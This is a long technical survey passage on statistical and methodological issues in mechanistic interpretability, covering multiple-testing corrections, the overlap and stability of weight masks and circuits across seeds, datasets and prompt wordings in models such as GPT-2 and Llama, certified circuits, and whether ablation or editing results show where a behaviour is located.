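Each test adds a chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For separate claims about ten fact sets, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and each claim needs at least 199 random masks. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. It is less strict overall, but the first step still requires a p-value of 0.005 or lower.

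A false p-value of zero is especially harmful here because it stays significant after any multiple-testing correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has a real effect, reporting b/B as the p-value will produce about 30 zeros.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. Every circuit beats all 100, so each p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.00067, which takes at least 1,499 random sets per circuit. All 75 circuits pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted claims, because even the largest p-value is below 0.05. This method suits a claim about the circuits as a group, while Bonferroni or Holm is better when a single false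 claim would be a serious problem.

Paired tests over seeds have the same limit. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) compares training methods for language agents using eight paired seeds and corrects six main comparisons with Holm's method. The eight paired differences can have 256 patterns of positive and negative signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, which gives at best 0.047, just below the 0.05 threshold. With seven seeds, it would be 0.094.

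### A worked report

The following table reports the WordNet experiment on GPT-2 small, with effects as log drops:

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Removing learned weight masks or random masks with the same sparsity in each module |
| Repetitions | 7 fact sets, 3 search seeds per set, 1 random mask per search |
| Original perplexity on target facts | Average 162.4; sets range from 51.9 to 299.9 |
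| Effect of learned masks | Average 1.12; set averages range from 0.61 to 2.12 |
| Effect of random masks | Average 0.13; set averages range from 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Paired difference | Average 0.98; 95% confidence interval over sets from 0.45 to 1.52 |
| Test across sets | Difference positive in 7 of 7 sets; two-sided sign test, p = 0.016 |
| Variation of learned masks | Standard deviation 0.53 between seeds and 0.49 between sets |
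| Test of one learned mask | Smallest possible p-value 0.25, even with all 3 random masks for its set |
| Change in control perplexity | Average −0.2 from 73.2; 90% confidence interval over sets from −1.5 to 1.0 |
| Selection | Checkpoints chosen by ΔPPL on target facts, control facts and ordinary text; no correction |
| Variation not covered | Other control facts, other wordings and other training runs of GPT-2 |

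## Does repeating the search find the same subnetwork?

Three searches for the same facts in GPT-2 small selected mostly different weights. Bayazit and colleagues compared the masks from three seeds for each of three WordNet fact sets. On average, only 3.7% of the weights selected by at least one mask were in all three. Yet every mask suppressed its target facts.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

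The figure of 3.7% is a Jaccard index, the number of elements that the masks share divided by the number that any of them contains. To judge whether it is low, we need the value for random masks. Suppose each mask selects every weight independently with probability p. A weight is then in both of two masks with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². For large masks, the expected index is therefore close to

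p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

For three masks, the corresponding value is

p³ / (1 − (1 − p)³).

The masks in this comparison had an average density of 1.2%. At that density, two random masks would overlap by 0.6% and three by 0.005%. Of the 42.5 million maskable weights, three random masks would share about 73, while the learned masks shared roughly 49,000. The learned masks' overlap of 3.7% is small, but it is more than 700 times what uniform chance would produce.

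Part of the excess overlap arises because the searches favour the same modules. Overlap was highest, at 10–12%, in the attention output matrix of the last block, where the masks are also unusually dense. But this concentration would have to be extreme to explain the average overlap of 3.7% on its own. Three random masks overlap that much only at a density of 29%, so all three would have to draw all their weights from the same 4% of the maskable weights. Comparing the observed overlap with that of random masks matched by head and weight magnitude would show how much of the agreement these two factors leave unexplained.

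A Jaccard index for three masks is also lower than one for two, because a weight counts as shared only if every search finds it. We can roughly estimate the index for pairs from the published sparsities. Each mask contains 1.2% of the weights, so three masks would cover 3.6% if they didn't overlap, but together they cover only 3.1%. Since 0.115% of the weights are in all three masks, about 0.27% must be in exactly two. The average pair then shares about 0.2% of the weights, which gives a Jaccard index of about 10%.

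Neuron masks were much more consistent across searches. Their overlap across three seeds was 34–44%, compared with about 0.08% by chance. The same calculation gives about 52% for pairs of seeds. There are far fewer neurons than weights to choose from, so the search has fewer near-equivalent options.

### Masks for different facts overlap almost as much

If the shared weights stored the target facts, masks for the same facts should have much more in common than masks for different facts. Bayazit and colleagues also compared masks that came from one seed but targeted three different fact sets:

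| Masks compared | Overlap of all three | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, different seeds | 3.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Same seed, different facts | 3.56% | 2.65% to 4.08% |
| Random masks of the same density | 0.005% | – |

The difference between the top two rows is negligible, so the overlap across seeds is not evidence that the searches found where a particular set of facts is stored. The shared weights may matter for any sentence of the form "A chart is a map", or the search may tend to select them regardless of which facts it targets.

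However, searches with the same seed may also draw the same random noise for each weight, which would make their masks more alike. A comparison of masks that differ in both seed and facts is missing. If their overlap is also about 3.5%, neither the seed nor the facts greatly affects which weights the masks share. If it is far lower, both the facts and the random numbers contribute. This check needs no new searches, because three seeds and three fact sets give nine masks, and 18 of the 36 pairs differ in both.

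The search results are more repeatable for modules than for individual weights. Across seeds and fact sets, the masks are densest in the same blocks and attention heads and, within the heads, in the weights that compute values. This pattern does not locate particular facts, because it is similar for different fact sets.

### Removing the union and the intersection

Another way to compare masks is to combine them and remove the result. Bayazit and colleagues removed every weight that any of the three seeds had selected (the union), those that at least two had selected, and those that all three had selected (the intersection). Each result below gives the change in perplexity on target facts, control facts and ordinary text, in that order:

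| What they removed | Share of weights | Result for weight masks | Share of neurons | Result for neuron masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask, on average | 1.2% | +379 / +0.7 / +0.4 | 4.8% | +396 / +22 / +4.1 |
| Union | 3.1% | +1,984 / +45 / +4.7 | 7.2% | +2,743 / +87 / +6.6 |
| In at least two masks | 0.5% | +4.9 / +4.5 / +1.1 | 4.5% | +291 / +16 / +3.7 |
| Intersection | 0.1% | +7.9 / +3.7 / +2.1 | 2.7% | +64 / +3.5 / +2.4 |

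The figures for the combined weight masks may be unreliable, because the paper prints the same twelve numbers in another table, which is supposed to combine masks for different fact sets from the same seed. Two different experiments are very unlikely to match to the last digit in every column, so at least one table is probably wrong. According to the text, the union also has six times the effect of a single mask, but the table gives 5.2 times. The neuron figures are not duplicated.

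If the weight figures belong to the comparison of seeds, the weights that every search selected had almost no effect by themselves. Removing them raised target perplexity by 7.9, less than the average of 24 for full-sized random masks on the same three fact sets. The suppression therefore depends on weights that differ between searches, or on the combination of shared and unshared weights. By contrast, the neurons common to all three neuron masks made up more than half of an average mask and produced about a sixth of its effect on target perplexity, with little harm to control facts.

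The union of the masks suppressed the target facts more strongly than any single mask, but it was less specific. It raised control perplexity from 73 to 118, while the individual masks had barely changed it. Bayazit and colleagues note that a random mask of the same size would do similar harm to control facts and ordinary text. Each search had balanced its removals to keep control predictions the same, and combining the masks evidently upset that balance.

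The size of the effect also gives some indication of whether the three masks disable the same mechanism. Based on average perplexities, removing one mask leaves the correct word with about 31% of its original probability, and removing the union leaves about 8%. If each mask completely disabled the same mechanism, removing the union would do no more harm than removing one mask, and the figure would stay near 31%. If the masks reduced the probability independently, it would fall to 0.31³, or about 3%. The actual figure is between these two, though general damage accounts for some of the drop below 31%.

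### Circuits from resampled data

A search such as EAP-IG, which scores edges using gradients averaged between a corrupted and an original text, doesn't draw random numbers, so it returns the same circuit whenever it runs on the same examples with the same settings. Repeating it is informative only if the examples or settings change.

Méloux and colleagues tested this on IOI, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Besides their 100 bootstrap datasets, they used new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits:

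| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
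| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of J share 2J / (1 + J) of their edges, so an index of 0.561 means they share 72%. This is far more agreement than the weight masks showed or than chance would produce. GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI have about 20 of 32,491 edges, and two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.0003.

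Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets for calling a circuit stable, which is equivalent to sharing 89% of the edges. Only one of the eight cases in the table reaches it, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, and that circuit has a single edge, which leaves little room for variation. The other seven cases average 0.50.

Paraphrasing appears to change the circuits less than bootstrapping does, but the two averages cover different tasks. On the five cases that have both figures, the gap is wider, with averages of 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.43 for bootstrapping. It is hard to see why resampling the same prompts should change the circuits more than rewriting them. A bootstrap dataset does carry less information, because it contains only about 63% of the original examples and the rest are repeats. But the circuits also differed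 in quality. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of examples, against 16% for paraphrased prompts. The conditions probably differed in more than the choice of prompts, so this comparison is a poor test of whether sampling or wording matters more.

Results vary partly because an edge matters more for some examples than for others. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of corrupting an edge often had a standard deviation across examples of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search averages these scores and then applies a cutoff, so small errors can change which edges it keeps. Suppose two edges near the cutoff have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. With 100 independent examples, the weaker edge ranks higher 36% of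 the time. With 1,000 examples this falls to 13%, and with 10,000 it almost never happens.

### Changes in the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search, including how it estimates scores, how it averages them over examples, and which activations replace those of removed edges. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven circuits per task with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest overlap for greater-than was 0.086, between a 10-edge circuit and the 28-edge median circuit, which shared three edges. For IOI, the lowest was 0.071, between circuits of nine and six edges that shared one.

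A very low Jaccard index can be misleading when circuits differ in size, because the index cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by that of the larger. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced an IOI circuit with 448 edges, while the median circuit had seven. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, the maximum possible for those sizes (7/448), so the larger circuit must have contained the entire smaller one. Comparing circuits of equal size, or measuring the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger, would avoid this problem.

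The circuits from different settings often performed equally well, but they may not be alternative mechanisms. On IOI in the Instruct model, the five circuits that used corrupted activations outside the circuit had between 3 and 12 edges, and all five disagreed with the full model on 69% of examples. Circuits this small may hardly affect the answer, in which case their scores mainly reflect the activations outside them.

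The strength of the corruption also matters. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompts' token embeddings, the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Large and small disturbances may affect different parts of the model, so these searches partly measured different things.

Even so, 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, found with many settings varied at once, used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of these 464 were in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 were in at least 30%. Only a few were in more than 80%, and the most frequent was the edge from MLP layer 10 to the final prediction. Reporting these frequencies instead of a single circuit would separate the edges that nearly every search finds from those that depend on the settings.

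### Different wordings use different circuits

Wu and colleagues separate the effect of changing the sample from that of changing the wording. To measure the effect of the sample, they drew four datasets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs. They did this separately for each sentence template in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Overlap was higher or about the same with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far an edge's activation moves, as with EAP-IG. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful, so their stability did not come from selecting irrelevant edges. More accurate scores can therefore reduce the variation between circuits found on different samples.

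Better scoring did not remove the variation between wordings. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 examples of the same task in different templates and found a circuit for each one. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They saw a similar dependence on templates for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

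This seems to conflict with the 0.80 overlap that Méloux and colleagues report under paraphrasing. A possible explanation is that a search over a mixed dataset averages the scores from several templates. The result can then remain stable as long as the mixture stays similar, even if no single template uses the whole circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of ways. In one example, they took a circuit from one sentence that was meant to encourage plural verbs. When they patched it in another sentence, the model favoured singular verbs instead. Their argument goes further than the evidence in one respect, because an unlimited number of wordings could still use a small number of circuits, as the two groups in GPT-2 small suggest. In practice, though, there is no principled way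 to predict which circuit a new wording will use.

They also tested whether training transformers to have few nonzero weights would help. As sparsity increased, circuits for different templates of one task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, and on one of the two coding tasks the increase was comparable. The model may have had fewer parts to use for every task, without having merged its methods for any one task. As with the masks for different facts in GPT-2, overlap within a task is informative only when compared with overlap between tasks.

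A circuit's score can also vary a great deal between examples even when its structure is sound. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, where f is the circuit's change in score between the corrupted and the original text, divided by the full model's change. If the full model's score changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, f is 21 and unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme values came from examples like this, where the full model's score hardly changed. On such examples, the less important edges also account for a larger share of the total effect, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of it.

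### Noise, redundancy and non-identifiability

Searches can disagree for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. One cause is noise, or error in the estimated scores. The two edges with true scores of 1.00 and 0.95 have a correct order, and a search will find it with enough examples. Mask searches have another source of noise: they may stop before reaching the best solution, as the searches in GPT-2 small did.

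If two edges can substitute for each other, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may return either one. More data will not determine which, because the redundancy is in the model.

Non-identifiability means that several answers satisfy the search's criteria equally well, so even unlimited data could not single one out. Redundancy in the model can cause this, but so can the criteria. Suppose a mechanism is a chain of ten edges, all of them essential. The smallest removal that breaks the chain is a single edge, so there are ten equally good answers with no overlap, even though the model has only one mechanism. The same could happen with weights if a prediction depends on 50,000 of them and removing any 5,000 would suppress it. A search that penalizes size could then select a different 5,000 on each run.

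The low overlap between weight masks is therefore compatible with facts that are spread over many weights, with several copies of each fact, and with a single compact mechanism that can be broken in many ways. Experiments could help to distinguish these possibilities:

| Cause of disagreement | What more data or longer searches should do | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Increase the overlap | Check whether masks that achieve a lower loss agree more |
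| Redundancy | Leave the disagreement | Remove the alternatives one at a time, then together |
| Many ways to break one mechanism | Leave the disagreement | Check whether removing a second mask adds harm after the first |

Méloux and colleagues similarly distinguish instability, which they measure, from non-identifiability, which is theoretical. We would expect unstable circuits if the true circuit were not identifiable, but finite samples and inaccurate scores can also cause instability. In their results for GPT-2 small, the overlap values sometimes formed separate clusters. The search may have been switching between a few distinct circuits, or a few edges near the cutoff may have been entering and leaving the circuit together.

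If several subnetworks produce the same effect, a researcher who wants only the effect may not need to know which one is right. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) controls a model's behaviour with circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active features. It links features in successive layers that are active on the same texts and point in similar directions, and keeps the links most specific to a behaviour such as toxicity. It then averages the directions of the linked features in each layer and adds a multiple of this average to the residual stream.

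Drawing new examples with different seeds left the averages and the reduction in the target behaviour unchanged. This is evidence that the effect is stable, but the circuit could still differ between seeds, because an average can stay almost the same when one feature replaces another with a similar direction. A test of circuit size shows more directly that different circuits can have nearly the same effect. In Gemma-2-2B, the 30 highest-ranked links reduced the toxicity score by 0.229, and all 179 reduced it by 0.244. The smaller circuit is part of the larger one, so their Jaccard index is only 30/179, or 0.17. Adding the other 149 links also made the text less fluent.

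### Certifying the stable part

A different response to instability is to keep only the elements that a search selects consistently. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical guarantee to this approach. They delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge or neuron enters the certified circuit only if its probability of selection is above a threshold τ, after allowing for statistical error from the limited number of runs.

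The guarantee covers any combination of up to r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting an example. The formula follows from the fact that an edited example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. All r edits disappear with probability pʳ, so they can change an edge's probability of selection by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ is therefore still selected in a majority of runs if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula.

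With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five edits at the same threshold requires deleting about 89% of the examples in each run, and covering 59, the most Anani and colleagues report, requires deleting 99%. Strong guarantees are therefore practical only when the dataset is large enough that the search still works on the small fraction left.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy with 12.9%, 12.5% and 1% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30%, 20% and 4%. Many of the edges that EAP-IG selected inconsistently were evidently unnecessary for these tasks. By contrast, removing the weights common to all seeds' masks in GPT-2 had almost no effect, though the circuit experiment kept only the certified circuit instead of removing it.

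Anani and colleagues also repeated the search in models that classify photographs, using different kinds of images. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than uncertified ones did, although both varied widely on one of the image collections. These results go beyond the guarantee, which covers only a limited number of edits to the original dataset, not an entirely new sample, a new sentence template, or a different rule for replacing the activations of removed edges.

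Certification also deals with noise better than with redundancy. If two edges can do the same job and the search selects each in about half of the runs, neither comes close to a 95% threshold, so the certified circuit omits both even though the behaviour needs one of them. The GPT-2 circuits kept their full accuracy, so certification cannot have removed anything essential to those tasks. But researchers should check for this kind of loss whenever a certified circuit performs worse than the original.

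## Does a larger effect than a random mask show where a behaviour is located?

The search adjusts the learned mask over thousands of steps so that removing it damages the target behaviour, while the random mask is drawn once and not optimised. The difference between their effects may therefore measure how well the search works and give little evidence about how the model is organised.

The inference from a larger effect to a location has four steps:

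1. Removing the learned subnetwork damages the behaviour much more than removing a matched random one.
2. If the selected weights had no special role in the behaviour, the two removals would do similar damage.
3. The selected weights therefore have a special role in the behaviour.
4. If a set of weights has a special role in a behaviour, the behaviour is located there.

The GPT-2 experiments support the first step fairly well. For all ten groups of facts that Bayazit and colleagues tested, learned weight masks did more damage on average than random ones. The second step is much weaker because a search can produce a mask that does far more damage than random ones even if no weight is special. The fourth is also doubtful because some weights matter greatly to a behaviour without containing anything specific to it.

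### A wide gap without special weights

A calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that removing one weight changes the log-probability of a target fact by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Suppose also that these changes are independent and that removing several weights at once adds their changes together. GPT-2 small has about 42.5 million maskable weights, and a mask at 98.6% sparsity selects about 600,000 of them.

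With a random mask, the positive and negative changes mostly cancel, and the total is typically around √600,000 × s, or 770s. If a search instead finds the 600,000 weights whose removal lowers the log-probability most, the average drop is 2.55s per weight, for a total of 1.5 million s. This learned mask does about 2,000 times as much damage as a typical random mask, although all the effects come from the same distribution. Removing the next 600,000 weights in the ranking would do 80% as much damage as removing the first 600,000.

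The learned mask would also look specific to the target. If a weight's effect on control facts is independent of its effect on the target, the mask changes the control facts by only about 770s, no more than a random mask does.

This calculation is not a prediction for GPT-2, because real effects do not add up so neatly and a real search cannot rank every weight correctly. But on the WordNet facts, the learned masks lowered log-probability only about nine times as much as the random ones, and a gap of that size does not require special weights. A learned mask can still be used to suppress a fact, even if the fact has no particular location, as in the calculation.

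### Masks in untrained networks

Early work on image classifiers showed how much a mask can achieve by itself. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues found masks that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on small colour photographs, compared with 10% for guessing on either task. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a subnetwork of a large network with random weights that matched a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. None of the weights in these subnetworks had been trained, so the information about digits and photographs came from the choice of mask.

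These results are most relevant to whether a subnetwork is sufficient for a behaviour, since the researchers kept the subnetwork and discarded the rest. Language and speech models show the same effect, including the speech model with random weights that recognised vowels with 74% accuracy once masked. In a removal experiment, by contrast, the model must already have the behaviour before a mask can suppress it. But damaging a behaviour is generally easier than creating one, so the flexibility of the search is at least as much of a concern. Requiring the mask to leave other behaviours intact makes the task harder, but a search over millions of weights has many ways to meet that requirement.

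### Optimising the control as well

The direct way to test the objection is to give the random location the same optimisation as the selected one. Wang and Veitch (2025) did this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* for edits that make a model more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer with misconceptions.

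They began by repeating an earlier experiment. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output, and selected the 16 heads where it was most accurate. To each selected head's output, they then added the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. As a control, they made the same kind of edit at 16 random heads, repeated over 16 random draws. Editing the selected heads gave much better results on a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this was strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

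However, both the choice of heads and the edit relied on the same measurements. At a head where the classifier does poorly, the average difference is mostly noise, so the edit is bound to be weak there. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced it with an edit trained for the purpose. In layer l, this edit adds

⟨a, o⟩ · Σₕ Wₕ bₕ

to the residual stream, where o is the combined output of the layer's heads, Wₕ is the matrix that writes head h's output to the stream, and a and b are trained vectors. Setting bₕ to zero for every other head confines the edit to the chosen ones. The training objective raises the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

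With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training all the heads' output matrices. In many cases, so did the same random heads that had looked useless before. The earlier gap between selected and random heads had come from the quality of the edit. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as the full training, though none of the five had scored high with the classifier. If the sample is representative, between about 70 and 430 of the model's heads would each be enough.

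The single-head result is slightly less extreme than it sounds because, as the method is described, the edit writes to only one head but its strength, ⟨a, o⟩, can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some special connection with how the model scores fixed answers.

The editing result may not apply to removal masks, because an edit can add information and a mask can only remove weights. But a weight mask in GPT-2 small involves 42 million choices, while an edit at one head has only about 4,200 adjustable numbers. The GPT-2 experiments did not test whether a mask trained within a random region of the model would work as well. Without that comparison, a wide gap between learned and random masks is weak evidence that the learned mask's location matters.

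### Changing a fact where tracing does not find it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether a method for locating a fact in a model predicts where an edit will change that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

They located the facts with causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. They then restore the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If most of it returns, those layers carry the fact.

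Next they used ROME to write a false answer into the MLP weights of one layer at a time. The rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. If facts are best changed where they are stored, the score should be higher in layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero.

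The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the fact, which is the closest to a removal experiment. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the edit had to restore the right answer to the noisy text, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

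Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing does show where the model carries a fact during a prediction, while an edit shows where an intervention can override that fact. An edit in one layer can apparently override information that accumulates over many others. A removal mask could likewise change the behaviour even if the removed weights don't contain the fact. It could interrupt the route between the stored fact and the output, or let another prediction outweigh it.

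### Trainable weights and necessary weights

Randomly selected weights can perform very well when the test is to train them rather than remove them. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, training a random 1% of the weights with reinforcement learning matched or beat training all of them, in small Qwen models on mathematics and a sorting task. The other 99% kept their pretrained values, and the model still used them in every prediction.

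At first sight this contradicts the removal experiments, in which random weights matter little. But training tests whether changing a set of weights can improve the output, while removal tests whether the output depends on their current values. Suppose a model computes

y = 5x + 0.01x,

with 5 and 0.01 as its two weights, and the correct output is 5.11x. Raising either weight by 0.1 solves the problem, so both are equally trainable. Setting the first weight to zero destroys almost the whole output, while setting the second to zero changes it by 0.2%. Only the first is necessary.

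According to the paper, random selections succeed because each training step can change the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions. An analysis of gradients in the half-billion-parameter model gave an estimate of about 44 effective directions. Each direction involves many weights, so a random 1%, or 4.9 million weights, can almost certainly reproduce a step in any of them. This explains the success at 1% better than the failure at much smaller fractions. Performance held up with 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01%, even though that is still 49,000 weights, over a thousand times the number of directions.

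The opposite also occurs, where weights are necessary but hard to train by themselves. A super weight is a single weight whose removal ruins a model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set such weights to zero in five models, using positions published in earlier research. ARC-Easy in the table is a set of four-option school science questions.

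| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

A larger effect than a random mask does not establish where a behaviour is located without evidence that the effect is specific to that behaviour. Removing one particular weight from Mistral-7B would damage almost any behaviour more than removing practically any random mask of the same size, but this doesn't show that the model's science, grammar and arithmetic are all located in that weight. The weight is necessary for them in roughly the way that a power cable is necessary for opening the files on a computer.

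The researchers removed the two largest weights from the MLP down-projections in five other models, and neither perplexity nor accuracy changed appreciably. They conclude that super weights are not universal. However, they did not search those models for the unusually large activations that had revealed the published positions, so the models may have super weights that are not their largest weights. The result still shows that magnitude alone is a poor guide to importance, because removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no appreciable effect even though they are bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

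Subramanian and colleagues also trained selected weights in OLMo-1B while freezing the rest. When they trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though only in one run. The researchers take this as evidence that important weights are hard to train in isolation. But they had tested the effect of removing only two weights in this model, so the importance of most of the weights they trained was unknown. The safer conclusion is that training only the largest weights lowers accuracy.

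### What the usual replies rule out

Bayazit's team anticipated some of these objections, and each of their checks excludes a particular alternative.

Control facts rule out weights on which everything depends, because a mask that contained a super weight would raise perplexity on control facts and ordinary text as well as on the target. The strongest check of this kind uses two halves of a question set. On average, the learned masks harmed their own half much more than random masks did, and the other half only slightly more. The separation was incomplete, though, because under two of the three kinds of training, the mask for the second half also harmed the first half clearly more than a random mask did. Control facts do not rule out the case calculated above, where a search collects thousands of weights that each happen to affect the target slightly. Such a mask would also leave the control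 facts intact, even facts that the search had never used.

Testing the mask on new wordings is a better check of that possibility. If a weight's small effect on one sentence were unrelated to its effect on another, a mask fitted to one wording would do no more than a random mask on another wording. In GPT-2 small, only about a fifth of the effect on log-probability carried over to new wordings, and there was no random mask for comparison. The later experiments on single facts in OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 are stronger evidence, because accuracy fell sharply on wordings that the search had not used. A mask that works on new wordings must affect something that different phrasings share, but that could still be one of several places where the fact can be blocked.

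The target facts also stayed suppressed when Bayazit and colleagues added randomly chosen weights to the removed subnetwork. This rules out the possibility that suppression depends on one exact combination of weights. But a mask with no special location would pass this test too. In the calculation, adding half a percent of the weights at random changes the total effect by about 460s, which is negligible compared with 1.5 million s.

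The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained only to express the target facts were less specific, and removing the weights they selected raised control perplexity by as much as 235. The team suspects that some of these weights compute the right answer in isolation, much as masks in untrained networks do, but are not responsible for it in the full model. This is a good reason not to infer necessity from sufficiency. But it does little to answer the objection about the search, because the main method's more specific masks had been trained for specificity and the expression-only masks had not.

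### Two circuits for one task

Even if a subnetwork is necessary, another part of the model may have just as strong a claim. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this by searching for a second circuit that avoids the first. The search uses DiscoGP's objective, which rewards a circuit for performing the task by itself and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do so. After it finds a circuit R, the next search adds the penalty

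λ · (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(lₑ) is the probability of selecting edge e.

For IOI, the task of choosing the right name, this produced two circuits in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the remaining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

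Guessing between the two names would be right 50% of the time. By the usual tests, each circuit is both sufficient and necessary, but the circuits share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, although random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

In the last column, the model surprisingly fails after the researchers remove A, even though it still contains 93% of B's edges. Presumably the thousands of other edges interfere, since they now carry signals from components that have lost part of their normal input. Removing a circuit can thus destroy a behaviour even when almost all of another sufficient circuit remains, so the failure does not show that the behaviour was located in A.

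Further searches produced 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had only three edges, and the search could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. The paper concludes that language models normally contain many distinct mechanisms for a task, with little overlap between them. Alternatively, the search may partly build these circuits, as it does in untrained networks. Both explanations are reasons not to treat any one circuit as the location of the task.

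*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives equally strong evidence of necessity. With any one of the paper's 75 circuits removed, the model answered at most one of 225 questions correctly, and usually none. This shows that the model as it stands needs those edges, but it does not rule out another circuit that could pass the same test.

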